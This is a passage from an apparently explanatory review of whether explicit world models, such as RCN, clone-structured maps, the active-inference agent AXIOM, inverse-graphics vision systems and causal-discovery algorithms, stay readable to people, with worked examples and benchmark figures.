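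A drawing of a feature shows only its shape, however, so a ring could be a capital O, a zero or a wheel. A feature with many flexible parts can also be drawn in many ways, and a person who looks at five of the drawings may misjudge the rest.

RCN is easy to trace, at least in principle. Each message about an on-or-off variable is one number that measures how strongly the evidence favours "on". A person can follow the numbers from an edge to a letter, though a real image involves a great many of them and they change with every round. For the same reason, nobody could predict the output exactly by hand, but people can make rough predictions, for example that covering a stroke will do less harm than erasing it.

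These models are easier to edit than most neural networks. A person can force a feature off, and the pixels it explained then become evidence for the other features that could explain them. Each noise parameter also has a defined meaning, such as the probability that a pixel is on when its feature is off. But letters share parts, so changing a corner in the model of "E" may also change "F", and the editor has to check every letter that uses the corner.

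Vicarious argued that a suitable structure makes a model more interpretable, and that this is worth a somewhat worse statistical fit. The argument is plausible for letters, but Vicarious did not support it with an experiment in which people tried to read the model. In the 2025 paper, George and colleagues used RCN's equations to predict what particular layers of the cortex do, which is some evidence that the model's structure is readable. But they are experts who built the model, so this is little evidence that others could read it. Its resemblance to the brain doesn't make it easier to read either, since by their own account, cortical circuits are not yet understood.

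### Maps made of clones

RCN copies a feature so that it can play different roles in different contexts. *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* (2021), by George, Rikhye and colleagues, applies the same idea to places. Their model learns a map from a sequence of observations and movements, even if many places look the same.

Suppose a corridor has four floor tiles, which are red, white, red and blue from left to right, and an agent sees only the tile it is standing on. A step to the right from a red tile leads sometimes to white and sometimes to blue. A model with a single state for "red" can only give each a probability of 1/2. A clone-structured graph has several hidden states, called clones, for each observation. With two clones of red, it can learn that a step to the right always leads to white from red₁ and to blue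 from red₂.

For observations x₁, …, xₙ and actions a₁, …, aₙ₋₁, the probability of a walk is

P(x₁, …, xₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁) = Σ P(z₁) ∏ P(zᵢ₊₁ | zᵢ, aᵢ)

where the sum runs over every way of choosing a clone zᵢ for each observation xᵢ. The model learns its transition probabilities by expectation maximisation, which repeats two steps. The first uses the current probabilities to estimate which clone the agent was in at each moment. The second resets each transition probability to the share of moves that followed it, counting uncertain moves as fractions. The probabilities start out random, because two identical clones would never become different.

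After training, a person can draw each clone that the model uses as a dot and each likely transition as an arrow. If learning has gone well, the drawing for the corridor is a line, red₁–white–red₂–blue, and the drawing for a room is a grid that looks like its floor plan. By construction, each dot is labeled with an observation and each arrow with an action. The graph is also easy to edit, unlike the Manhattan language model, which had no such arrows. If somebody blocks a doorway, deleting the arrows through it is enough to make a route-finding algorithm go another way.

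Even here, the names red₁ and red₂ are interchangeable, as the names of the two groups of birds were, so a person can tell that red₂ is the third tile only by looking at its neighbours. Expectation maximisation can also stop at a solution that isn't the best, in which one clone represents two places or two clones represent the same place. A person can spot these mistakes by comparing the model with a floor plan.

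That check depends on the environment being a room. A room is flat, each place in it has only a few neighbours, and people already know what a map of it should look like. Suppose a rat runs round a track and gets food on every fourth lap. A good model needs four copies of the track, one for each lap, and the reason would be unclear to someone who didn't know about the food. If the observations are words, the clones of "bank" stand for the different contexts the word occurs in. A vocabulary of 10,000 words with 30 clones each gives 300,000 states. There is no natural way to lay these out and no floor plan to compare them with. People could still follow any one arrow, but they would have to work out what each clone meant from the sequences that lead to it.

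### Object models in Monty

Monty, a system from the Thousand Brains Project, also ties its models to physical space, but it models objects. The project grew out of Numenta, where George had earlier worked with Jeff Hawkins on a theory of the cortex. Monty learns an object by moving a sensor over it and storing a set of points in three dimensions, each with features such as colour and curvature. It recognises an object by working out which stored object, in which position, fits what the sensor detects next. In a 2025 paper, Leadholm, Clay and colleagues tested Monty on 77 simulated household objects and found that it could recognise them in new orientations and with noisy sensors.

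A person can plot such a model and see a mug, and can also read the system's current guess, such as that the mug is lying on its side. As with RCN's edges, the meaning comes from fixed coordinates. Household objects suit this format well, but it's harder to say what coordinates a model of a contract or a friendship would have, and a plot of one would not be recognisable at a glance.

### Astera's programme

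The people behind RCN now have funding for a much larger project. In February 2026, George left Google DeepMind to become head of AI at Astera, a research organisation, and Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, also from DeepMind, joined as research lead. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) announced over $1 billion in support over the next decade. Lázaro-Gredilla is to lead work on world models with hierarchical latent variables, for planning far ahead.

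McCaleb, Astera's co-founder, says that nobody can reliably interpret the decisions of current models, which he counts as an unsolved safety problem. The announcement suggests that brain-inspired systems could be "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive", but it doesn't describe a way to inspect them or set a target for readability. Astera's programme page, *Neuro-AI*, doesn't mention interpretability. One of the research questions it lists is how to efficiently learn world models with hierarchical latent variables.

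The new models may not look much like RCN. In 2020, George and colleagues wrote that learning complex graphical models "remains a significant challenge", and that the answer would probably combine graphs and programs with neural networks that speed up learning and inference. Their subject matter will also be harder to read. A person can draw an RCN feature that has no name, because the feature breaks down into edges. A planning system might learn a latent variable for something like "getting ready to leave the house", which covers looking for keys, turning off the oven and putting on a coat. No single drawing would show what these have in common, so a person would have to collect many cases in which the variable was on and guess what it represents, much as researchers do with neurons.

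## What can be read from an active-inference agent that learns from pixels?

An active-inference agent uses one generative model of its surroundings to perceive, learn and choose actions. People have usually written these models by hand for small tasks, so their parts had names from the start. *AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that instead builds much of its model from the pixels of a video game, without a neural network. This makes it a good test of whether active-inference models stay readable when the agent learns them.

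### How active inference works

Exact inference is often too slow, so the agent works with an approximate posterior Q, which the literature calls its beliefs. It improves Q by reducing a quantity called variational free energy. For latent variables s and an observation o, this is

F = E[ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s)] = KL(Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)) − ln P(o)

where E is the average over Q. The KL divergence measures how far Q is from the true posterior, and is zero when they match. The last term, −ln P(o), is the surprise, which is large if the model gave the observation a low probability.

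In the wet pavement example, the probability of a wet pavement was 0.44, so the surprise is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. If the agent sees the wet pavement but leaves its probability of rain at 0.2, the divergence adds 0.14 and F is 0.96. Raising that probability of rain to 0.45 lowers F to 0.82, the lowest value any belief about rain can give. To reduce F further, the agent has to learn, which means changing the numbers in its model.

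The agent also scores its plans. Friston, Heins and colleagues (2024), in *From pixels to planning*, define the expected free energy of a plan π, which the agent tries to keep low. In simplified notation, it is

G(π) = −E[ln P(o | c)] − E[information gain]

The c stands for the agent's preferences, which the model expresses as probabilities, so a preferred outcome such as scoring a point has a high P(o | c). In a game, this term serves as expected reward. Information gain is how much the new observations would change the agent's beliefs. An agent may therefore try an action that looks unrewarding because it expects to learn from it.

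Albarracin and colleagues claim that a generative model dissolves the explainability problem, but this depends on people being able to look up these beliefs and preferences. They limit the claim to readers who are "fluent in the operation of such models". For everyone else, they propose adding levels that take the agent's beliefs as data, and a large language model that puts those beliefs into words. But a language model can give a fluent account that doesn't match the beliefs, so somebody would have to check it. The paper is a proposal with no experiment, and all seven authors list an affiliation with VERSES, a company that sells active-inference software.

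### AXIOM's four mixture models

AXIOM also comes from VERSES. It consists of four mixture models, the same kind of model that sorted birds by their beaks.

| Mixture model | What it sorts | Components | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot | Pixels | Objects | 32 |
| Identity | Objects, by colour and size | Types of object | 32 |
| Transition | Changes from one frame to the next | Motions | 500 |
| Recurrent | Situations an object is in | Interaction clusters | 5,000 |

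The slot model describes each object with ten numbers. Two give its position, three its colour, two its velocity and two its width and height, and the last counts how long it has been out of sight. Each pixel has five numbers, for its place on the screen and its colour. If x is an object and y is one of its pixels, then

y ~ Normal(Ax, diag(Bx, σ))

A and B are matrices of zeros and ones that learning never changes. A selects the object's position and colour, which are the average position and colour of its pixels. B selects the object's width and height, which determine how far its pixels spread, and σ is the variation in their colour.

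The number of components grows with experience. For each new data point, the program calculates how well every existing component predicts it. If the best one does well enough, the program updates that component. Otherwise it adds a new one, up to the maximum.

Every 500 frames, the program also looks for pairs of similar interaction clusters and merges a pair if the model then predicts rewards and motions at least as well on data it has generated itself. For example, if a ball has hit the bottom of the screen in five places and the player lost a point each time, the five small clusters can merge into one long one that also covers places where the ball hasn't yet landed.

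### From a falling bomb to a predicted reward

In the game Explode, a bomber drops bombs and the player moves a bucket along the bottom of the screen to catch them. The player gains a point for each bomb caught and loses a point for each one missed. Suppose a bomb is just above the bucket. The component numbers and positions below are invented, but the steps are the ones AXIOM follows.

1. The slot model assigns the bomb's pixels to one object and estimates its ten numbers.
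2. The identity model finds that the object's colour and size match type 3.
3. The recurrent model takes the object's position and velocity, the type and position of the nearest object, and the player's action. A type 3 object falling towards a type 1 object just below it fits cluster 212, which predicts a reward of +1 and motion 8.
4. The transition model applies the linear rule for motion 8. If the bomb is at height −0.80 and falling by 0.04 per frame, and the rule adds 0.01 to its speed, the bomb will be at −0.85 in the next frame.

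To choose an action, AXIOM simulates 512 plans of 32 actions each, three times over. It adds up the predicted rewards along each plan, plus 0.1 times the information gain, and gives slightly less weight to later steps. It then carries out the first action of the best plan and plans again.

### Results on ten simple games

Heins and colleagues designed ten games with single-colour shapes, several of them modelled on arcade classics such as Pong and Breakout. They compared AXIOM with two neural-network agents, BBF and DreamerV3. BBF learns which actions lead to reward but has no world model, while DreamerV3 learns a neural world model. Each agent played each game for 10,000 steps, with ten random seeds. The table gives the mean total reward.

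| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM had the highest mean in six games and tied for the highest in two. The paper describes AXIOM's average reward as higher or on par in every game, but this is wrong for Cross and Drive, where AXIOM came last in the paper's own results. In Drive, BBF led by 12 points, with standard deviations of only 4 for AXIOM and 6 for BBF.

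The results mainly show that AXIOM learns quickly. When Heins and colleagues let the neural agents play Hunt for 100,000 steps, BBF eventually matched the score AXIOM reached in 10,000. The games suit AXIOM because the same team designed both the games and the agent around simple objects that move smoothly and seldom interact.

The agent did better still in a version where the team used their knowledge of each game to hand-tune the distance at which objects start to interact. Its mean score rose from −68 to −18 in Cross and from −49 to −22 in Drive, better than both neural agents.

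AXIOM used between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, depending on the game, compared with 6.47 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. But nobody could step through 300,000 parameters by hand, so even the smallest AXIOM model fails Lipton's simulatability test.

### Which parts of AXIOM can a person read?

A reader can easily trace a single prediction from the expected reward back to the interaction cluster, then to the two objects and their pixels. Tracing why AXIOM chose one plan over another is much harder, because each decision involves about 49,000 simulated steps (512 × 32 × 3), most with several objects.

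Position, colour, width and height have reliable names because the researchers fixed how A and B connect them to the pixels. The learned types, motions and interaction clusters are labelled only with numbers. Heins and colleagues give "ball in free flight" and "paddle moving left" as examples of motions, but the program doesn't produce these descriptions.

A reader can still learn a lot about an unnamed component. Each object type has an average colour and size, and each motion has a rule that a person can use to work out where an object will go. The team also drew interaction clusters on the game screen, coloured by expected reward. In Impact, a version of Breakout, a red cluster at the bottom shows that AXIOM predicts the loss of a point when the ball gets past the paddle. Like RCN's mid-level features, these clusters have no names but are tied to visible places.

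Such a drawing leaves out much of what a cluster contains, including velocity, the player's action and often the distance to the nearest object. There may also be thousands of clusters, up to a maximum of 5,000. The paper plots the number in use for one game, Explode, where it falls steeply as clusters merge.

Calling a slot an "object" is accurate only in simple scenes. A slot is a patch of similar colour, so a red and white ball could take up two slots. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they have tested AXIOM only on simple shapes of a single colour.

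The drawings helped the researchers understand an odd result in Cross, a game in which the player has to get through eight lanes of traffic. A version of AXIOM that ignored information gain scored −7, far better than the standard version's −68. Its clusters covered only the area near the bottom of the screen. After a few collisions, it predicted that trying to cross would lose points, so it stayed put and was seldom hit. The clusters showed this prediction, whereas watching the game would have shown only that the player stayed put.

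As with RCN, though, the people who read the model were the ones who built it, and the paper reports no experiment in which others tried to read AXIOM or predict its behaviour. The drawings should allow rough predictions, for example that the player will try to keep the ball off the bottom edge, but nobody has measured their accuracy.

### Changing the colours

In one experiment that comes close to the editing test, Heins and colleagues changed the colours of everything on the screen after 5,000 steps. AXIOM identifies objects partly by colour, so it created new object types and had to relearn how they behave. Its score often dropped and then recovered.

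The change can also make a label wrong. In Explode, the identity model had learned one type each for the player, the bomber and the bomb. After the change, it assigned the bomber to the type it had used for the player. If someone had labelled that type "player", the label would now be wrong, although the type itself had not changed.

The team then repeated the experiment, but when the colours changed, they removed colour from the calculation that identifies objects, so that AXIOM had to rely on shape. In Explode, the objects kept suitable types and the score no longer dropped. The edit made no difference in Hunt and Fruits, where some rewards and obstacles have the same shape. This meets the editing test, because a person who understood the model could have predicted both results.

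The edit worked because the designers had fixed which three numbers represented colour. With DreamerV3, a researcher would first have had to find every place where the network represents colour. But nobody changed an individual motion or interaction cluster to see whether that had the expected effect, so the experiment doesn't show how well people can edit the learned parts.

Before the edit, AXIOM was no more robust than the neural agents. DreamerV3 also lost points in some games and recovered, while BBF seemed unaffected, possibly because it had learned so little by then. All three were robust when the team changed the objects' shapes instead.

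### What happens in larger models?

Friston and colleagues have proposed renormalising generative models, a more general way to build large models. The name comes from a technique in physics that replaces many fine details with a few coarse variables. The models have several levels, each summarising patterns in the one below. *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference* (Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues, 2026) explains how an algorithm builds them.

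The algorithm first groups variables that tend to change together, such as neighbouring pixels. It then gives a number to each distinct pattern in a group. If two pixels go through (0,0), (0,1), (0,1) and (1,1), the group goes through states 1, 2, 2 and 3. The next level repeats the process on these states and the way they change. A state near the top can therefore stand for a sequence of events.

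Each of the lowest states has an exact meaning. State 2, for example, means that the first pixel is off and the second is on. Higher states are also easy to expand into lower ones, because each variable gets its prior from only one group in the level above. As with RCN's features, a person can generate downwards from a high-level state, and here the result is a clip. But the person still has to decide whether the clip shows "the paddle hits the ball" or "the player is about to score". The number of patterns can also grow quickly. Four on-or-off pixels have 16 possible patterns, and four such groups have 65,536, although the algorithm numbers only those that occur in the data.

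Friston and colleagues applied these models to handwritten digits, short films, birdsong, music and Atari-like games. They chose not to run benchmarks, arguing that active inference aims to maximise model evidence, the probability that the model gives to the data. Nine of the ten authors were affiliated with VERSES. Zaghw and colleagues, who include Friston, have since translated the code from MATLAB to Python and reproduced several demonstrations. One is a simplified game like Pong, learned from pixels. In another, a drone observes a moving object in three dimensions, a richer setting than AXIOM's two-dimensional games, but the structure-learning algorithm received sequences of states instead of camera images. The tests showed that the Python code gives the same results as the MATLAB code, but did not compare it with other methods, which Zaghw and colleagues leave for later.

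They also found that the program differs from the published equations. Suppose the model has a count of 1 for each of two outcomes. The equations use the average of the log probability, −1, while the program uses the log of the average probability, ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference almost disappears once the counts reach 100 each. When data are scarce, however, a person who traced a prediction with the published equations would get the wrong numbers, so an explicit model is readable only if its description matches its code.

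Da Costa and colleagues, two of whom work at VERSES, regard structure learning at scale as unsolved, but they narrow the search by fixing most of the structure in advance. The algorithm chooses only how far the model extends in time, how many levels and separate factors it has, and how much it remembers about past motion. A reader who knows one model will therefore recognize the format of the next, but still has to work out what the learned states mean.

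Heins and colleagues admit AXIOM's basic assumptions about objects are "engineered rather than discovered autonomously". They hope later versions will learn such assumptions from data, so that the method can handle Atari games or Minecraft. This could make AXIOM less readable. If it learned its own replacements for A and B, the ten numbers might no longer correspond to position, colour or size, and people would have to work out what each one meant. Some active-inference agents already use neural networks for parts of the model, which raises the same problem.

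## Do vision models with hand-built renderers stay readable when more is learned?

AXIOM's slots were readable because the researchers fixed how each slot's ten numbers connect to the pixels. Other vision systems make this connection with a renderer, a graphics program that draws a picture from a description of a scene, such as the shapes and positions of the objects and the direction of the light. An algorithm interprets a photograph by finding a description whose picture matches it. Researchers call this inverse graphics, or analysis by synthesis. *Understanding in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 review, describes the results as easy to interpret. But people supplied most of the parts in the early systems, and newer systems learn more of them.

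### How the search works

If S is the scene and I is the observed image, the posterior is

P(S | I) ∝ P(S) · P(I | render(S))

Here P(S) is the prior over scenes, and the likelihood measures how well the renderer's drawing matches the image. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and proportionality is enough to compare two scenes.

The vision models in *Approximate Bayesian Image Interpretation using Generative Probabilistic Graphics Programs* (Mansinghka, Kulkarni and Perov, 2013) each needed fewer than 20 lines of probabilistic code. *Picture* (Kulkarni, Kohli and colleagues, 2015) turned the method into a programming language and used it for faces, human bodies and simple objects. Its body program located heads, arms and feet more accurately than a trained detector did on a set of pictures that included many partly hidden people sitting down. It could handle these pictures because the researchers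 had written into the prior that knees bend only in natural ways, a change that anyone who knows what a knee is could make.

A later system, 3DP3, can also infer objects that are completely hidden. In one test, Gothoskar, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2021), in *3DP3*, simulated a depth camera, which records the distance to the nearest surface at each pixel. It faced a cracker box, and there might have been a mug behind the box. Each object had a prior probability of 0.9 of being present. The likelihood was

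P(I | S) = ∏ (0.1 · 1/D + 0.9 · Normal(Iᵢ | Rᵢ, σ))

where Iᵢ is the measured depth at pixel i, Rᵢ is the depth in the drawing and D is the greatest possible depth. Each pixel therefore has a 10% chance of an arbitrary reading. If D is 2 metres and σ is 1 centimetre (both invented here), a pixel that matches exactly scores about 36 and one that is far off scores 0.05, some 700 times less.

A typical search would go like this:

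1. It starts from a random scene, perhaps with the box too far left and the mug in plain view.
2. It tries moving the box. Positions that match more pixels score far higher, so the box soon ends up in the right place.
3. It tries moving the mug. Anywhere in plain view, the mug spoils many pixels. Behind the box it spoils none.
4. It tries removing the mug. With the mug already out of sight, the drawing doesn't change, so only the prior affects the score.

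The search sometimes accepts a worse scene, under a rule that makes it visit each scene in proportion to its posterior probability. The share of visited scenes that contain the mug is then an estimate of the probability that the mug is there. If h is the share of the mug's possible positions and orientations in which the box would hide it, this probability is roughly

P(mug | I) = 0.9h / (0.9h + 0.1)

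| Position of the box | Reported probability of a mug | h implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Wide face towards the camera | 0.37 | 6.5% |
| Turned, so that it hides less | 0.31 | 5% |
| Closer to the camera | 0.63 | 19% |

The box explains why no mug is visible, just as the sprinkler explained the wet pavement. Gothoskar and colleagues used only 20 samples per estimate, so the fall from 0.37 to 0.31 could be due to chance, although the formula does imply a fall. A reader can also look at the sampled scenes, which show the mug in various places behind the box.

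### What a reader can see and correct

3DP3 arranges the objects in a tree, where each object's parent is either the room or another object it lies flat against. Five objects can form 6⁴ = 1,296 different trees. The search moves between trees by detaching one object and attaching it elsewhere.

Gothoskar and colleagues tested 3DP3 on 2,949 real images of 21 household objects, starting each search from the estimates of a neural network, DenseFusion. With an error limit of half a centimetre, 3DP3 was more accurate than DenseFusion for 17 objects, equally accurate for one and less accurate for three. For the bowl, DenseFusion's accuracy was 0.50 and 3DP3's was 0.93, which fell to 0.87 when the model ignored contact between objects. 3DP3 was about 20 times slower than DenseFusion.

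In 3DP3, an arrow from a box to a clamp means only that a face of one touches a face of the other. It doesn't mean that the box supports the clamp, because the prior doesn't include gravity or favour the lower object as the parent.

Newer systems do represent which objects support others. *Support2Sim* (Chopra, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds a scene from one photograph inside a physics simulator. A vision-language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, lists the objects and infers a support graph, in which an arrow from a ladle to a bowl means the ladle rests on the bowl. The program places each object only after placing the things it rests on, then adjusts the positions and tests the scene under gravity. Across 50 scenes, 325 of the 373 support links held in a ten-second simulation, compared with 273 for the best competing method.

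A reader can check this graph against the photograph one link at a time. If the ladle spans two bowls but the graph links it to only one, adding the missing link makes the program search for a position that touches both. In 16 scenes with many contacts, placing objects according to the graph raised the number of working supports from 72 to 116 out of 129. Chopra and colleagues also found the system highly sensitive to the quality of the graph, so a correction could help a lot, but they did not test corrections by people.

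Their score measures whether the simulation matches the graph that GPT-6.1 Sol inferred, which may differ from the real scene. If the graph wrongly shows a spoon resting on a plate, a simulation that reproduces the mistake gets full credit.

*Real-to-Sim for Highly Cluttered Environments via Physics-Consistent Inter-Object Reasoning* (2026) computes the same kind of link from measurements that are easier to check: the gap between two objects, and whether the upper one's centre of mass lies above the lower one. A person can measure both in the model. Passing both tests is necessary for a stable scene but doesn't guarantee one.

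### Where the human terms come from

If somebody replaced every variable name in Picture's face program with a meaningless one, a reader could still identify the light variable, because it goes into the renderer's light setting and changing it changes the shading. The hand-written renderer determines what the variable means. This is a stronger answer to Wentworth than the "periodic" building block was, because light and position are features of the physical scene.

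The renderer doesn't determine the name "mug", however. 3DP3 uses that name because people labelled each training image with the type of object it showed. If they had used "plant pot" instead, the rendered images would be the same. People choose the names of relations too. The prompt in *Tetris3D* (2026) has a model label each link "stack", "lean", "contain" or "touch", so readers always see a familiar name, even where none of the four fits well.

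*GenMatter* (Li, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that is not given a library of objects. The model groups moving points into small blobs called particles, and particles into clusters that move together. It explains depth and motion measurements from pretrained networks rather than drawing a full picture. In a test with moving dots, 150 people judged whether two marked dots belonged to the same object. The model's accuracy across the 27 videos closely followed theirs (r² = 0.86), but for two versions without clusters r² was only 0.35 and 0.41.

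This is good evidence that the clusters correspond to what people see as objects, at least in simple displays. But the clusters have no names, and Li and colleagues regroup the particles in every frame, so a person who labels a cluster "dog" has to check that the label still fits in the next frame.

### Learned shapes, materials and physics

3DP3 learns an object's shape from five depth images. It divides space into small cubes and gives each a probability of being full. Across the 21 objects, the learned and true shapes overlapped by 92% to 98%. A person can look at the learned shape and see which parts are uncertain, because cubes hidden from every camera view stay near their starting probability of 0.5. This worked only for single objects of a known type.

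Picture's face model is harder to read. It divides the face into the nose, eyes, lips and outline, and uses 99 numbers for the shape of each part and another 99 for its texture, or 792 in all. People named the four parts, but an algorithm found the directions of variation from laser scans. A reader who wants to know what the 37th number for nose shape does has to change it and look at the new face.

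Support2Sim gets its shapes from a neural network that turns a photograph into a complete three-dimensional surface. People can view the surface from any side, but nothing on it marks which parts the network filled in. In one example from another system, the same network put a second face on the back of a character's head. That error was easy to see, but a slightly wrong handle on the far side of a jug would be hard to notice.

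Materials have names in ordinary graphics software. In *Thinking in Blender*, He, Luo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write a program for Blender, a widely used graphics package, from a single image. Claude first made a list of named objects, then refined their shapes, materials and arrangement, and finally the lighting. The researchers could move an object, change its texture or add a lamp without repeating the other steps.

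The names were more reliable than the values. On one set of test scenes, the drawings had an average score of 13.6 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about a fifth of the full brightness range but was still better than the rival system's 12.3. A single image can also fit more than one set of values. A surface that reflects 80% of the light under a lamp of strength 0.5 looks just like one that reflects 40% under a lamp of strength 1. The program sets materials before lighting, so a wrong value can stay in the material setting under the correct label, "base color". He and colleagues warn that early errors can spread to later stages. The program also gives only one interpretation, with no probabilities. For a basket of bread sticks, mostly hidden from view, it produced round loaves.

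Physics is a harder case because a still photograph reveals little about it. Support2Sim uses a hand-written physics engine, and GPT-6.1 Sol estimates each object's mass. A reader knows exactly what "mass" does in the engine, but the estimate can be wrong, since a full kettle and an empty one can look identical. If a neural network replaced the engine, people could still read where each object was and where the network predicted it would go, but they could no longer look up the rule behind the prediction. Researchers have a reason to make this change, since Support2Sim handles only rigid objects and other researchers already use learned models for objects that bend.

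### Learned renderers

A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a neural network that learns one scene from many photographs. Given a point in space and a viewing direction, it returns a colour and a density, and a fixed formula combines these along each line of sight. The coordinates are readable, but the boundary between the cup and the table is encoded somewhere in the network's weights. A related method, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene with many coloured blobs, each with an explicit position and size. Each blob is readable, but the basic method doesn't record which blobs make up the cup.

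He and colleagues write that such models usually can't be edited like a graphics program, although some versions partly separate objects or lighting. In *Bayes3D*, Gothoskar, Ghavami and colleagues (2023) similarly criticize these methods for typically producing no scene graph. Bayes3D, a faster successor to 3DP3, itself gave up some of that structure for simplicity. It assumes that every object stands directly on the table, so its graph can't show a stack.

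A network can also learn both the scene description and the renderer. The Picture paper described such networks as learning an "implicit graphics engine". The images then don't determine what the variables mean. Suppose an object is turned by 10° and the light comes from 30°. One network could store 10 and 30, while another could store their sum, 40, and their difference, 20, and have a renderer that converts them back. Both would draw the same picture, but raising the 40 to 60 would turn the object and the light by 10° each. There are endless ways to mix the variables like this, so the problem is worse than label switching, where a person only has to sort out the order of the groups. A hand-built renderer rules out these mixtures because it accepts only the original angles.

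Training a network on pictures in which only the lighting changes can push it to represent lighting separately from other factors. But someone has to choose each factor in advance, and many tasks have little need for them. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) accepts that full inverse graphics is often unnecessary for vision. A system that only has to recognise cups may do well without inferring the position of the lamp.

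### The argument from game engines

Steven Byrnes worried that a program describing the whole world would be too complicated to read. A commenter in the same discussion replied that people already use large symbolic models, such as the Unity game engine, Pixar's film renderer RenderMan and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz. The commenter considered these models far more interpretable than learned neural models, even if no single person understands all of any one of them.

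A model may be readable even if no one person understands all of it. A programmer who wants to know why a shadow is too soft can read the code for lights and ignore the code for collisions. Different people can understand different parts, as long as the parts affect each other in limited and documented ways.

But people designed these systems to be worked on by other people. They chose the divisions, named the functions and rewrote code that their colleagues found confusing. Searching only for accurate predictions doesn't encourage any of this. The commenter acknowledged that the hard part was reproducing the human ability to build such models, and that automatic program writing was still at an early stage. Byrnes agreed that readable models could be useful, but doubted that one would be enough for an AI with human-level general abilities.

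The examples also leave out most of what a world model has to contain. A game engine has rules for light and collisions, but artists design the kitchen, and the engine has no rule that the kettle is probably near the sink. Knowledge about kitchens has to cover a great many special cases, unlike the rules for light, which apply everywhere.

Automatic program writing has improved greatly since that exchange in 2022. The Blender programs from Claude Opus 4.7 have named objects and separate settings for materials and lights, much as a human artist's file would. These programs are evidence that AI can write readable scenes for a renderer built by people. They don't show whether a system that learned its own engine would produce a readable one.

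## Can people read and trust a causal graph learned from data?

A person drew the sprinkler graph from common sense. Causal discovery algorithms can learn such graphs from a table of measurements, with a column for each variable and a row for each day, patient or cell. The result is a Bayesian network in which an arrow from X to Y also means that changing X will tend to change Y. The columns usually have names already, so the main doubt is whether the arrows are right.

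The algorithms can't try every graph. Three variables allow 25 graphs without loops, and ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸. Checking them all at a billion graphs per second would take over 130 years.

### How algorithms find the arrows

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, relies on tests of independence. Suppose that someone has recorded rain, the sprinkler, wet pavement and slipperiness every day for years, and that rain or the sprinkler usually wets the pavement, but not always.

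1. PC starts with a link between every pair of variables, six in all.
2. Rain and the sprinkler turn out to be unrelated, so PC deletes the link between them.
3. Once PC takes wetness into account, neither rain nor the sprinkler helps to predict slipperiness. It deletes those two links, and the three that remain all meet at the wet pavement.
4. Rain and the sprinkler are unrelated overall but become related on wet days. This is explaining away, which requires a common effect, so both arrows must point to the pavement.
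5. If slipperiness caused wetness, then rain and slipperiness would also become related on wet days. They don't, so the last arrow runs from wetness to slipperiness.

PC assumes that the true graph has no loops and that no unrecorded variable affects two recorded ones. It also assumes faithfulness, which means that variables look independent only when the graph implies it. Two effects that exactly cancel each other would violate faithfulness, and so would the strict either-or rule in the original sprinkler program. Under that rule, rain and the sprinkler completely determine wetness. Once PC takes both into account, wetness has no variation left to relate to slipperiness, so PC deletes the correct link between wetness and slipperiness. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) notes that faithfulness is untestable.

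Greedy equivalence search, or GES, scores graphs instead. It starts with no links, repeatedly adds the one that improves the score most, and then removes links as long as that helps. Ramsey, Glymour and colleagues (2016), in *A million variables and more*, score each variable and its parents by

2L − c · k · ln n

where L is the log-likelihood, k is the number of parents plus one, n is the number of rows and c is a penalty that the researcher chooses. With their settings of n = 1,000 and c = 4, a new parent must raise 2L by 27.6, which means explaining about 2.7% of the variance that the other parents leave unexplained. GES makes much the same assumptions as PC, and its guarantee of finding the best graphs holds only as the amount of data grows without limit.

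NOTEARS, which Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, introduced, turns the search into a numerical problem. It puts the strength of every possible arrow in a matrix W and looks for the values that minimise

‖X − XW‖² / 2n + λ‖W‖₁, subject to tr(exp(W ∘ W)) − d = 0

X is the data and d is the number of variables. The first term measures prediction error, and the second favours graphs with few arrows. The constraint rules out loops. W ∘ W squares each entry of W, and the exponential adds up all the routes from a variable back to itself. For two variables with arrows of strength 1 in both directions, the left side of the constraint is about 1.09, and it is zero if either arrow is missing. NOTEARS doesn't need to assume faithfulness, but the basic version assumes linear effects and no hidden common causes, and it may not find the best graph.

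### Different graphs, same observations

PC could direct every arrow in the example only because the data included the sprinkler. If the data had covered only rain, wetness and slipperiness, PC could not have directed any of the arrows.

| Graph | X and Z overall | X and Z once Y is known |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | related | unrelated |
| Z → Y → X | related | unrelated |
| X ← Y → Z | related | unrelated |
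| X → Y ← Z | unrelated | related |

The two chains and the fork can each produce any probabilities of the form P(x, y) · P(y, z) / P(y). As *Challenges and Opportunities with Causal Discovery Algorithms* explains, they therefore have the same likelihood, so more data would not help to choose between them. Only the collider, in the last row, can be distinguished from the others. PC and GES return a whole class of equivalent graphs and leave some links without a direction. People can often supply the direction from what they already know, such as that slippery pavements don't cause rain, but that knowledge doesn't come from the data.

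Stronger assumptions can also make it possible to tell from the data which variable is the cause, for example if effects are linear and the noise doesn't follow a bell curve. *FoundCause* (2026) tested a pretrained neural network on real pairs of variables where the cause is known. The network was right for 76.5% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Its weighted score on the benchmark was 68.4%, slightly below an older method's 69.8%.

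A hidden common cause can mislead a reader more than a missing direction. Suppose the data include umbrella sales and wet pavements but not rain. The two are related, so GES links them, and a reader can't tell from the graph that selling umbrellas doesn't wet the pavement. FCI, a relative of PC, allows for hidden causes, but a link in its graph may mean only that two variables share a hidden cause.

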